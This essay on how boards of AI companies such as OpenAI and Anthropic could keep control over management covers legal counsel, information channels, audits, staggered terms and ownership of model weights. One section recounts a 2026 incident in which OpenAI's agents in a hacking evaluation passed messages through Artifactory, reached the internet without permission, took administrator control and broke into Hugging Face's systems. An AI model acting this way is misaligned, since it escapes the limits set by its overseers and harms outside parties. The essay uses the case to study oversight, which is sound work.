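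Advance payment is the most useful of the three during a dispute, because the company pays the legal bills as they come due. In 2008 a Delaware court let Troy Corporation take this right away from a former director before bringing claims against him. The legislature changed the law the following year, and a board can no longer remove the right after the conduct in question unless the bylaws already allowed it to. Bylaws usually give officers the same protection, so the company may also pay the dismissed chief executive's lawyers.

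Directors who lose a power struggle may be left without insurance coverage. Most policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, no matter when the decision took place, so a former director depends on the people who replaced him to keep renewing it. Many policies also exclude suits by the company against its own directors, and a reinstated chief executive might want the company to bring such a suit. The nonprofit or trust could solve much of this by buying a separate policy for its directors, paying several years' premiums in advance, and negotiating a narrower exclusion.

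### Special committees and mutual funds

Companies already give some directors their own lawyers when management or a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. When a controlling shareholder wants to buy out the other shareholders, for example, the board typically forms a special committee of directors with no stake in the outcome, who choose their own lawyers and bankers and can reject the deal. Delaware courts have treated deals more leniently when a committee had these powers, so controlling shareholders have a reason to grant them.

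Lawyers are not enough if the committee won't use its power. In 2004 the controlling shareholder of Southern Peru, a copper producer, proposed that Southern Peru buy another of the shareholder's mining companies. Southern Peru's special committee had well-known lawyers and bankers, but its mandate was only to evaluate the proposal, and it put its effort into making the shareholder's price look reasonable. In 2011 a Delaware judge found that Southern Peru had overpaid by more than $1 billion.

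Special committees have done better against chief executives. At the chipmaker Atmel, directors from outside management dismissed the co-founder after a committee's investigation, according to Delaware Litigation's *Cancellation of Special Stockholders Meeting Improper* (2007). The court upheld the dismissal but would not let the board cancel a shareholders' meeting he had called to review it, as Morris James' *Court of Chancery Upholds Special Committee Action* reports. A nonprofit board that answers to no shareholders would not face such a meeting.

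The closest parallel to OpenAI is Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain whose board fired its chief executive, Arthur Demoulas, in 2014. Employees walked out, customers boycotted the stores, and the company nearly went bankrupt before a buyout brought him back. By 2025 he was fighting a new board, and three of its five directors heard rumours that his lieutenants were preparing another walkout. The three formed a committee that excluded his remaining ally on the board, then suspended him and his key lieutenants while a law firm investigated. They dismissed him after mediation failed, and Laster (2026), in *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, upheld the suspension and the dismissal.

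OpenAI's directors could have tried a suspension too, which would have given them time to investigate, although the staff might have revolted anyway. Besides a careful legal process, Market Basket's directors had the support of Demoulas's three sisters, who together held a majority of the votes. The directors also suspended, at the same time as him, the people most likely to organise a walkout.

Mutual funds offer a precedent for permanent counsel. A fund usually has no staff of its own. An investment firm, called the adviser, sets it up, manages it and collects the fees, and the fund's independent directors are supposed to keep those fees fair. The directors' lawyers often also worked for the adviser. In January 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that if the independent directors have a lawyer, the lawyer must be independent of the adviser. The rule applied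 to funds that rely on certain common exemptions from investment law, which meant most funds. At least once a year, the directors must check whether any work the lawyer has done for the adviser in the past two years is limited enough not to affect the lawyer's judgement, and record their reasons.

The rule does not require directors to hire a lawyer, and the SEC dropped a stricter test it had first proposed. The rule's results are hard to measure. In 2003, about a year after funds had to comply, New York's attorney general revealed that several advisers had let favoured clients trade at the expense of ordinary investors. Independent lawyers had not prevented this, but they could hardly have advised directors about trades that nobody had told the directors about.

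### Hiring the firm before there is a dispute

Separate lawyers can make a board slower and more suspicious, and a lawyer who bills by the hour has little reason to call a problem minor. Like a board office, separate lawyers may also make executives more guarded. WeWork's management argued that it would hesitate to seek legal advice if hostile directors could read the advice. Bouchard accepted that this might happen but held that the board's authority came first.

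Much of the friction comes from hiring the firm in the middle of a fight, when doing so can look like an accusation. If the board hires a firm in a quiet year, its lawyers can attend an ordinary meeting every few months, learn the bylaws and contracts, and draft resolutions the board might need. At ten hours a month and $1,500 an hour, that would cost $180,000 a year. The board should also be able to act faster, because a new firm would need days to read the documents.

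The board would have to choose a firm that does no work for the company, and a two-year test like the SEC's would be a sensible minimum. Finding such a firm may be hard, because almost any large law firm would like to have OpenAI or Anthropic as a client.

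## How can a board learn what the chief executive does not tell it?

A board's lawyers and analysts can work only on problems the board knows about, and most of what a board knows comes from the chief executive. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model of this dependence in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish the right to make a decision from effective control over it, which they argue depends on who has the information. They use a board and its management as one example.

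In the model, management looks for a project and the board has the final say. Each side can spend effort finding out what the possible projects are worth. The board succeeds with probability E and management with probability e. If the board succeeds, it picks the project it likes best. Otherwise it approves management's proposal, because a project picked blindly could be a disaster and management's favourite is on average worth something to the board too. If neither side learns anything, no project goes ahead. Management therefore decides when it knows what the projects are worth and the board does not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

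Suppose that management knows enough to decide in nine cases out of ten (e = 0.9), and the board learns enough in one out of five (E = 0.2). Management then decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, the board decides 20%, and nothing happens in the other 8%. If better information raises E to 0.6, management's share falls by half, to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, even though the board has gained no legal power.

As the board learned more, management would probably put less effort into developing proposals, as it does in the model, since it develops them partly because it expects to carry them out. If management's effort, e, fell in proportion to 1 − E, e would drop from 0.9 to 0.45. Management would then decide only 18% of cases, but in another 22% neither side would find anything worth doing.

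The model also offers a reason why a chief executive might keep quiet. Suppose management could give the board something that makes the board's own inquiries easier. Whenever those inquiries succeed, management gets the board's favourite project for certain instead of a 90% chance of its own favourite. Management gains from this only if the board's favourite is worth more than 90% as much to it as its own. When a company's mission and revenue conflict, the board's favourite will often be worth much less than that to management.

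Two of the model's assumptions fit a mission-guarding board badly. One is that management's favourite project never hurts the board, whereas releasing a dangerous AI model could defeat the board's purpose. Aghion and Tirole consider harmful projects in a footnote, where an uninformed board can refuse approval until management produces verifiable information that rules out the harm. But this works only if management needs approval. At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has to step in to stop a release.

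The basic model also assumes that the subordinate cannot quit, because every decision in it leaves both sides at least as well off as doing nothing. Better information gives a board more control over its decisions, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's staff from threatening to leave in 2023.

### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

Helen Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. By her account, he had also several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked.

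Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, replied that the company was disappointed to see Toner return to these issues. He cited WilmerHale's conclusion that concerns about safety had not caused the dismissal, and the staff's overwhelming support for Altman. Neither point establishes what Altman told the directors. Taylor and Larry Summers also wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman highly forthcoming, and Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. OpenAI has said that his ownership of the fund was temporary and that he did not profit from it. The company launched ChatGPT as a research preview, so executives may sincerely not have seen it as a matter for the board.

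The directors seem to have learned some of these things by luck. According to the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, one director overheard a conversation about the fund at a dinner party. An employee stopped another director after a board meeting to ask about a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft had begun in India without the required safety approval. Toner, by contrast, checked what Altman told the board. When he said that a safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4, she asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one.

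### A director's right to inspect records

Delaware law gives every director of a corporation the right to do what Toner did and examine the corporation's books and records, for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role. If management refuses, the director can go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where the corporation has to prove that the purpose is improper. A single dissenting director can use this right without a board vote. California law gives directors an even broader right and, as written, also covers companies incorporated elsewhere that have their head office in the state. It is unsettled whether California's law would override Delaware's at OpenAI or Anthropic.

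The weakness is that a director must first suspect something and know roughly which document to ask for. Management can stall, since even a fast court case takes weeks, or discuss sensitive matters by phone to avoid creating documents. A director who becomes a nuisance may also lose his seat, as Ira Weiss did at FairX.

At OpenAI, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the nonprofit's board. They have a right to the nonprofit's records, but the company that builds the models is a separate corporation. An observer seat on the company's board gives them the board's papers, but not a director's statutory right to inspect everything else. Anthropic's trustees are not company directors either, and they rely on the directors they elect and on the advance notice that the company has agreed to give them. A company's bylaws could fill this gap by letting any member of the guardian body see any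 safety record within, say, two days.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors can look for problems that no director yet suspects. They check whether a company's risk management works, and they report to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that the companies building the most capable models should have an internal audit team, which none of them seemed to have when he wrote. In his scheme, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief auditor tells it how far to trust that assessment.

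The auditors would compare the company's safety policy with what its staff do, by attending meetings, interviewing people and reading documents. They would ask how the company chose which dangerous abilities to test for. They would also sit in on discussions of the results, because the researchers who build a model often test it during training, and their interest in releasing it may bias how they interpret a worrying score.

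A plan approved by the board would set what the auditors examine and when, so they would report even if nobody suspected a problem. A board office with its own analysts, by contrast, would mostly answer the directors' questions. The drawback of a plan is that it may not keep up with the technology. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the frequency of audits as one of four design problems, because audits have to keep pace without slowing everyone down. The other three are what the auditors cover, how much technical access they get, and whether to use employees, who can better protect secrets, or outsiders, who are more independent.

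Management could block the auditors by limiting their access or by keeping them busy with expense claims instead of model testing. Schuett warns that executives often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He also says it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything at OpenAI in 2023. Going by Toner's account, it might have helped with one complaint, because an auditor could have checked what Altman told the board about safety processes. An auditor would have found out about the fund only if the audit plan covered executives' outside interests.

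### Reports from staff

Employees usually know about a problem before auditors do. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them and external auditors 10%.

The audit committees of listed US companies must have a procedure for anonymous staff complaints about accounting. California extended the idea to AI safety in SB 53, a law on the most capable models that took effect in January 2026. Large developers must give employees who work on the most serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. At least once a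 quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for anyone accused in a report.

This is the closest thing to a legal guarantee that bad news will reach an AI company's board. But a quarter is a long time in this industry, and a chief executive who is merely evasive would not meet the threshold. The law also leaves management in charge of the channel. It refers to the developer's directors, which at OpenAI probably means the company's directors, and Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is not one of them.

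Schuett would make internal audit the contact point for staff who want to report concerns. Staff might trust auditors more than managers, and sensitive technical details would stay inside the company. A mission-guarding board could go further and have reports sent straight to the committee's chair or its law firm. Management's main way to block any such channel is to make staff afraid to use it. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and the three safety researchers it fired in 2026 said former colleagues were afraid to speak. To protect staff, the company could be required to get the committee's consent before dismissing anyone who has recently made a report.

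A board also needs to turn an employee's report into evidence it can use in public. In 2023 OpenAI's board had Mira Murati's material but not her public support. If an auditor or a law firm uses company records to confirm a complaint, the directors can cite the records without exposing the employee.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

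Evaluators who work inside a company's offices can see problems that a visitor would miss. Whether the board hears about those problems depends on the evaluators' contract. If management hires them, it can decide what they look at, read their draft before the board does, and choose not to renew the contract.

OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack shows why the scope of an outside review matters. The company asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it limited their analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July. That week includes the attack but not the earlier decision to let the evaluation continue, and a board judging its management would most want to know about that decision.

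The accord's committee and auditor could both be more useful if the committee hired the auditor, set the scope of the audit and received the report directly. The committee would then have the same control over a safety audit that audit committees have over a financial one. If management keeps those powers, the report will cover whatever management chose to have examined.

### When did directors learn of the Hugging Face attack?

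The attack is a good test of these channels because OpenAI published a detailed technical report on it. The trouble began in Artifactory, a system that gave the agents controlled access to software packages. The agents used it to leave each other messages and later to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | Agents exchanged messages and got forbidden access to the internet | An internal team saw some of this |
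| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking evaluation whose agents were misusing Artifactory | Responders; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control, and rebuilt the system; hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July | Responders; the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp what the messages meant |
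| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody, as far as the report shows |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in | Security staff and, during the response, senior executives |

Directors do not appear in this chronology. OpenAI's statement, published on 21 July and updated until 29 July, refers to regular briefings of the Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026). The committee therefore knew by the end of July and probably by the 21st, eight weeks after the internal team's first sighting. OpenAI has not disclosed in either document when it first told a director. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the incident, so the date may still come out.

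Nothing in the technical report suggests that Altman hid the early signs from the board. The leaders responsible for incidents had not understood those signs themselves. A board therefore also needs a way to learn what the chief executive doesn't know, and several of the proposed channels would have done little here:

- A director could have demanded the response team's records, but had no reason to ask for them before the attack became public.
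- A yearly audit could easily have missed the whole episode, since the agents went from their first message to administrator-level control in under seven weeks.
- The team that saw the agents' behaviour in May had no obvious wrongdoing to report, and probably nothing that would have met California's threshold.
- Evaluators who examine models before release would have missed the model mainly responsible, a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

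Evaluators with access to internal tests might have done better, and so might a fixed reporting rule that doesn't depend on anyone judging how serious an event is. The rule could require the company to notify the committee within 24 hours whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission or takes control of a system outside its task. The committee would then have heard in late May and again in late June or early July.

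OpenAI has since begun work on rules for escalating such incidents by severity. The rules are meant to set out which teams respond and who may stop a test. As the technical report summarises them, they do not require anyone to notify a director.

### Directors without the time or expertise

Critics of these proposals can fairly ask what a part-time director would have done with a notice in May. A message between two software agents may mean nothing to a banker. The reports on the Hugging Face attack alone run to 37 pages from OpenAI and 91 from METR and Redwood. Aghion and Tirole's model supports this worry. In it, a superior who oversees too many matters learns less about each, and the more urgent a decision is, the more likely the superior is to approve it after a cursory look. AI companies racing each other have to make many urgent decisions.

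The objection is strongest for technical judgements, such as whether a safety test would have revealed a dangerous ability, and directors need analysts for those. But they can learn many useful facts by asking simple questions that require no training in machine learning, such as who owns a fund, whether a panel approved a feature, or why staff let a test continue after an alert. The committee also has at least one member, Christiano, who could have explained what might happen if agents passed notes to each other, although he joined only in September.

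A committee will find it harder to get enough time than enough expertise, because management usually sets the release date. If it learns of a problem two days before a launch, it must either approve the launch without enough evidence or confront management. It would be in a better position if the rules automatically postponed a release until it had received the evidence it requested. Management would then have a reason to send the evidence early, since a slow answer would delay the release.

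## Do staggered terms and protection from removal make a board harder to displace?

Directors can act on what they learn only while they hold their seats. How easily an opponent can take those seats depends on who chooses the directors.

In most companies, shareholders elect the directors. A mission-guarding board elected this way answers to the people whose returns it may have to reduce, and anyone who gathers enough votes can replace it.

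In many nonprofits, the existing board members choose new ones. Under the bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, the directors were the nonprofit's only voting members. They elected one another every year, filled vacancies, and could remove a colleague with or without cause. A majority of the directors could therefore replace the others, although nobody outside the board could vote them out.

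Outsiders can also appoint directors, as Anthropic's trust does for most of the company's board. An opponent would then want to replace the trustees, who serve one-year terms.

### Nine seats in three classes

Suppose a company has nine directors and its shareholders elect all of them every year. An opponent with a majority of the votes can take all nine seats at the next annual meeting. If the board is staggered, the directors are split into three classes of three that serve three-year terms, and only one class is up for election each year. The opponent then wins three seats at the first meeting. It needs five for a majority, so it has to win again a year later, which would give it six.

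An opponent may be able to get around staggered terms. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) calls a staggered board "effective" only if shareholders cannot undo it without the board's consent. The staggering therefore has to be in the company's charter, because shareholders can usually change the bylaws alone. Shareholders must be unable to enlarge the board, or the opponent could add ten seats, fill them, and outvote the original nine directors. They must also be unable to dismiss directors mid-term except for cause, which means serious misconduct or neglect, not disagreement. Delaware law protects directors on a staggered board from removal without cause unless the charter provides otherwise.

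The table shows how long a challenger would wait for a board majority if it started its campaign at a random time of year and won every vote.

| When directors face election | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All together, every year | None | 1 year | 6 months |
| All together, every three years (not allowed in US states) | None | 3 years | 18 months |
| One-third every year | 1 year | 2 years | 18 months |

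Staggered terms give a challenger the same average wait for control as electing the whole board every three years, but the challenger can't avoid the wait by arriving just before a meeting.

Two elections are also riskier for a bidder than one. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share today and will be worth either $130 or $70 in a year, and a bidder could make it worth 20% more. To win the first vote, the bidder probably has to make a firm offer, say $110, and keep it open until the second vote. If the value rises to $130, the shareholders will refuse. If it falls to $70, they will accept, and the bidder will pay $110 for shares worth $84 even with the 20% improvement.

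### The evidence from takeovers

Staggered boards became a strong takeover defence in the 1980s, when companies began adopting the poison pill. A pill lets the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if anyone acquires more than a set stake, typically 10% or 15%, without the board's approval. This makes a hostile purchase ruinously expensive. Only the directors can withdraw the pill, so a bidder has to replace them before it can buy the company.

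Bebchuk and colleagues collected all 92 hostile bids for US companies that began and ended between 1996 and 2000. Of the 45 targets with effective staggered boards, 27 (60%) were still independent nine months later, compared with 16 of the other 47 (34%). The first bidder succeeded against 16% of the targets with effective staggered boards and 32% of the rest. Only one bidder won a first election against an effective staggered board, and none won a second.

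This is good evidence that staggering delays a hostile majority, though the sample is small and companies chose their own defences. The targets with effective staggering were larger (their median size was $704 million, against $280 million for the others), but a statistical model that controlled for size, the price offered and other defences produced nearly the same gap.

It is much less clear whether staggered terms are good for companies. Bebchuk and colleagues estimated that they cost shareholders of companies facing hostile bids 8–10% of their value. Gordon replied in *Takeover defenses work. is that such a bad thing?* that staggered terms keep a company's bargaining power from depending on the date of its annual meeting.

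Later researchers tried to separate the effect of staggering from the effects of other traits of the companies that adopt it. In October 2010 a Delaware court weakened the staggered boards of some companies, and another ruling restored their strength within two months. Alma Cohen and Charles Wang concluded from the movements in share prices that investors thought staggering lowered a company's value. Amihud and Stoyanov (2017), in *Do staggered boards harm shareholders?*, found that the result lost its statistical significance once they dropped a few penny stocks, very small companies or shares traded off the main exchanges. In their reply, *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, Cohen and Wang (2017) found the harm mainly in large companies.

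Other studies reached different conclusions. *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) describes data from 1978 to 2015 in which companies gained value after adopting staggered boards. In *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon examined up to 2,961 companies and found no significant average effect. Cremers, Sepe and Masconale dispute that conclusion in *Is the Staggered Board Debate Really Settled?*

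*Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) may be the most useful of these studies for AI companies because it examines companies that did not choose to stagger their boards. In 1990, Massachusetts imposed staggered boards on companies incorporated there. Over the next seven years, their market value relative to their assets rose by an average of 14.3% compared with similar companies elsewhere. They also spent more on research and obtained more patents. The gains were concentrated in young or research-intensive companies, and in a separate sample, staggering was associated with lower value at mature ones.

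These studies of value all measure whether shareholders gained. A mission-guarding board may have to make shareholders poorer, so even a clear result wouldn't settle whether it should have staggered terms. Bebchuk and colleagues' finding about control is more relevant, but directors and management are usually on the same side in a hostile takeover, while a mission-guarding board may need protection from management.

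### Would staggering have saved OpenAI's board?

In November 2023, the people trying to displace OpenAI's directors had no votes to use against them, so there was no election to delay.

Secure terms might have helped earlier, when the directors feared losing their majority. The 2017 bylaws allowed up to seven directors. If those bylaws still applied, Toner's departure would have left Altman, Brockman and one ally with three of the five votes, enough to fill the two empty seats. With their appointees, they would have had five of seven votes and could have removed the other two directors without giving a reason.

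Staggered terms and removal only for cause would have kept those two on the board, but in a minority. Stopping the takeover would also have required a larger majority for new appointments. With a two-thirds requirement, Altman's side would have needed four of the five votes. The rules would also have had to prevent a simple majority from repealing these protections. Under the 2017 bylaws, only the directors voted on amendments, so the majority that the protections were meant to restrain might have been able to repeal them.

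A rule that directors can be removed only for cause would also have protected Altman. The board could still have dismissed him as chief executive, but without provable cause he might have kept his board seat and a director's usual access to the board's papers and legal advice. A charter could avoid this by ending the chief executive's board seat when the job ends.

The three directors who left in the settlement agreed to go, though Public Citizen, a campaign group, argued in a letter to California's attorney general that they seemed to have lost their seats for doing their duty. Staggered terms can't stop a director from agreeing to leave, and they give a director who expects to lose anyway little reason to stay.

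Before the poison pill existed, takeover lawyers knew that staggered terms might not keep a board in place. A bidder could buy most of a company's shares and wait for the elections. Even directors with years left to serve would probably then resign, because staying would hurt their reputations and only postpone defeat. The pill deterred bidders from buying the shares first. This gave directors a reason to fight, since a bidder might lose interest before the second election it needed to win control of the board. OpenAI's directors were closer to the position of directors before the pill, because nearly all the staff were threatening to leave.

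Circon, a US maker of medical devices, had a fully effective staggered board but still struggled to keep its sales staff. In August 1996 a larger company, U.S. Surgical, offered $18 a share for it. The directors refused, and they kept control despite losing two seats at the first election. U.S. Surgical withdrew in 1998, before the second election, after agreeing to be taken over itself. During the fight Circon spent heavily on incentives for its salespeople, but its chief executive said no amount of money was enough to keep them. Sales stayed roughly level for 26 months, and Circon then sold itself to another buyer for 17% less than U.S. Surgical had first offered.

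### Making a resignation worth less

Directors can always quit, but the rules can determine what happens to their seats and therefore how much an opponent gains by driving them out. OpenAI's directors could fill vacancies as well as create them, so Altman could bargain over who would replace them.

One remedy is to require a minimum number of continuing directors, meaning people who were on the board before the dispute. For example, the charter could bar the board from reinstating a dismissed chief executive or changing its own rules for six months unless three of them remain. D'Angelo, the only director to stay, could not have met that requirement alone. The legal risk is considerable, because in the late 1990s Delaware courts struck down poison pills that only continuing directors could withdraw, and pills that a new board had to wait to withdraw. A limit written into the charter would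 be more likely to survive in court than one the board adopted itself, but opponents could still challenge it.

Delaying a resignation is legally simpler. The 2017 bylaws made a resignation effective on delivery unless the director named a later date or an event. OpenAI's directors could have offered to leave when the WilmerHale review ended, which would have kept them in office until March 2024. A standing rule could set a minimum delay of 60 days. The staff would then have had to keep up their threat for two months rather than a few days, though with Microsoft's offer open they might have left instead.

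The board could also name reserve members when there is no crisis and brief them regularly. If a director resigned, the next person on the list would take the seat automatically. In 2023 the reserves would have received the same letter from the staff and might well have brought Altman back, but Altman and Microsoft's executives would not have discussed their names in a text thread first. The list would need regular updating, because people take new jobs and acquire conflicts of interest.

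Having an outside body appoint replacements changes the bargain most, because directors cannot trade away seats they have no power to fill. A court, a university or another charity could choose the replacements within a fixed period, such as 30 days. It might know little about AI, and everyone with an interest in the company would lobby it. Reserve members could serve until it decided, so the board would not be empty during a crisis.

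### When the protected board is the problem

Staggered terms and protection from removal also make a bad board harder to displace. The standard argument against takeover defences, which goes back to the legal scholar Henry Manne in 1965, is that managers work harder and waste less if someone can buy the company and replace them. Daines and colleagues cite research that links staggered boards to weaker monitoring of management and worse acquisitions. Investors have mostly accepted the argument. Between 2000 and 2020, the number of S&P 500 companies with staggered boards fell from 300 to 54. The Standard (2026) reports that Anthropic's board will become staggered once its founders' special shares are gone, which would go against this trend.

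The objection is stronger against a self-electing nonprofit board. It has no shareholders to vote it out and no share price to show how well it is guarding the mission. The people it serves, in OpenAI's case all of humanity, have no vote. Its members could sincerely misjudge a danger, or stop reading board papers, and keep their seats for years.

Protected directors could also come to side with management. Protection from removal benefits whoever is on the board when it takes effect, so a company could adopt it just after directors friendly to management had taken over. At OpenAI today, it would mainly protect people who sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. If management had won over all nine members of a staggered board, a reformer who controlled every new appointment would still need two annual rounds of appointments to get a majority.

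A single six-year term, with no reappointment, would eventually remove an idle director who is otherwise protected from removal, and no director would have to please anyone to be chosen again. But the board would lose experienced members, and an opponent can use term limits to force out directors, as happened to independent directors at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The limits should therefore be in place before anyone knows whom they will remove.

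A duty to publish reasons would help with honest mistakes. The rules could give the board a week to explain why it had dismissed a chief executive or halted a release, with confidential details going to the attorney general. Outsiders could then judge the decision even if they could not reverse it.

Someone outside the board needs the power to remove a director for misconduct or neglect. The charter could list the grounds, such as repeated absence, a hidden conflict of interest or disloyalty to the mission. California's attorney general already supervises charities that operate in the state, but he is an elected politician whom a large AI company could pressure. It would be safer to let him bring the case and have a court decide it on evidence. But a court would be a poor judge of whether a model was too dangerous to release, so directors who were honestly wrong about that would probably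 stay until their terms ended.

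## Could a board hold compute, model weights or intellectual property outside management's reach?

Directors with secure seats still have little to bargain with if everyone else can leave and carry on the same work elsewhere. In 1990 the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore argued that whoever owns the things people need for their work has power over those people, because anyone who leaves loses access to those things. OpenAI's staff would have lost very little by moving to Microsoft in 2023, because Microsoft already had the right to use OpenAI's technology.

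A board could try to change this in four ways:

- The nonprofit owns the patents, code and trademarks and licenses them to the company on conditions.
- The company encrypts the model weights, and management cannot decrypt them alone.
- The nonprofit holds the contract for compute, or a reserved share of the capacity.
- An outside escrow agent keeps a copy of the technology and releases it if certain events happen.

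OpenAI's best-known critics have asked for nonprofit ownership of its most advanced technology, but their list of demands does not include split keys, a compute contract or escrow. None of the three is an established proposal for an AI company's board, which would have to adapt split keys from cryptography, the compute contract from cloud contracts and escrow from the software industry.

### Who has owned OpenAI's technology?

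OpenAI's founders agreed in 2015 that its technology "would be owned by the foundation and used for the good of the world", as quoted in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that let Musk's main claims go to trial. According to the ruling, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into its new capped-profit company in 2019. The nonprofit still controlled that company but no longer owned the technology itself.

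In return for the transfer, the nonprofit received a capped stake in the company, set at fair market value by an independent valuation, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the transfer was central to Musk's case at trial. But the jury did not decide whether it was proper, because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

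Artificial general intelligence (AGI) was supposed to be an exception. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's licence did not cover them. In April 2025 Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter that Hart signed, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to preserve this arrangement. It demanded that AGI belong to the nonprofit or to a similar body whose only job is to see that people use AGI responsibly and for everyone's benefit. Such an owner could have subsidised access to AGI, or even handed control of it to a government body.

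OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, but a follow-up letter from Not for Private Gain (2025) still marked nonprofit ownership of AGI as "No by default". The coalition focused on winning a legal duty to put the mission first, which it considered more important than ownership.

The October 2025 restructuring gave the nonprofit access to the technology, but the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) does not list ownership among the conditions. OpenAI Group PBC presumably owns the technology as the successor to the capped-profit company. In a dispute, access alone would not let the nonprofit stop others from using the technology, as ownership would. Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a poignant loss" but conceded that nonprofit governance of AGI might be hard to reconcile with selling shares to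 the public.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen focused more on what OpenAI's technology was worth. He wanted California's attorney general to examine how the company's intellectual property affected the premium that a for-profit OpenAI would owe the nonprofit, according to The Markup (2025). He had estimated the premium at $30 billion or more. The precedent was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock. A payment like that can fund a lot of charitable work, but it doesn't give the nonprofit any say over what the company does with a model.

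### Licensing the technology back to the company

If OpenAI did transfer its technology to the Foundation, the arrangement could work like this:

1. The company assigns its patents, copyrights, trademarks and trade secrets to the Foundation, and promises to assign whatever it develops later.
2. The Foundation licenses everything back on conditions. The company might have to get the safety committee's approval for each release and keep the weights in approved data centres.
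3. If the company breaks a condition, the Foundation gives it a short time to put things right and then asks a court to enforce the condition.
4. As a last resort, the Foundation ends the licence, and the company loses the right to use the technology.

The promise about later work matters most because AI technology ages quickly. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1, which came out two years earlier. If the nonprofit had kept its 2019 technology but received nothing since, its models would now be obsolete.

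The law also protects some of these assets better than others. Copyright covers code, but it may not cover weights, since no person wrote them. Companies therefore protect weights mainly by keeping them secret. A trademark can stop former employees from using the ChatGPT name, but not from building a rival product.

Mozilla uses a version of this arrangement for its trademarks. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns them and licenses them to its subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, which builds the Firefox browser. Anyone may copy and change Firefox's code, but they need Mozilla's permission to call a changed version Firefox. In 2006 Debian, a volunteer project that distributes the Linux operating system, wanted to ship the browser with its own changes and without the official logo. Mozilla objected, so Debian renamed its version Iceweasel and didn't return to the Firefox name until 2016.

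Mozilla could enforce its condition because the penalty was small, leaving Debian's users with a working browser and costing Mozilla little. But Debian was an outsider, so the case is little evidence of whether a foundation could use a licence against its own company's management. The Mozilla Foundation hardly needs the licence to control management, because it owns all of the Mozilla Corporation and can replace its directors. OpenAI's lawyers cited Mozilla as an example of a nonprofit that controls a business, but outside investors and employees own most of OpenAI's shares.

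### Splitting the key to the weights

A licence depends on a court to enforce it, whereas encryption can stop someone from opening a file in the first place. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a key among several people. Suppose the key is a number, s. The company picks two more numbers, a and b, at random, which gives a curve:

y = s + ax + bx²

The company then gives each of five people a different point on the curve and destroys the original key. Any three of them can combine their points to work out the curve and therefore s. Two people learn nothing about s, because every possible value still fits their two points. To require four people instead of three, the company would add a term in x³.

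Suppose management holds two of the five shares, the board holds two and an escrow agent holds one. The table shows who could unlock the weights.

| Who cooperates | Shares | If three are needed | If four are needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Management alone | 2 | Locked | Locked |
| Board alone | 2 | Locked | Locked |
| Management and the agent | 3 | Unlocked | Locked |
| Board and the agent | 3 | Unlocked | Locked |
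| Management and one of the board's shareholders in the key | 3 | Unlocked | Locked |
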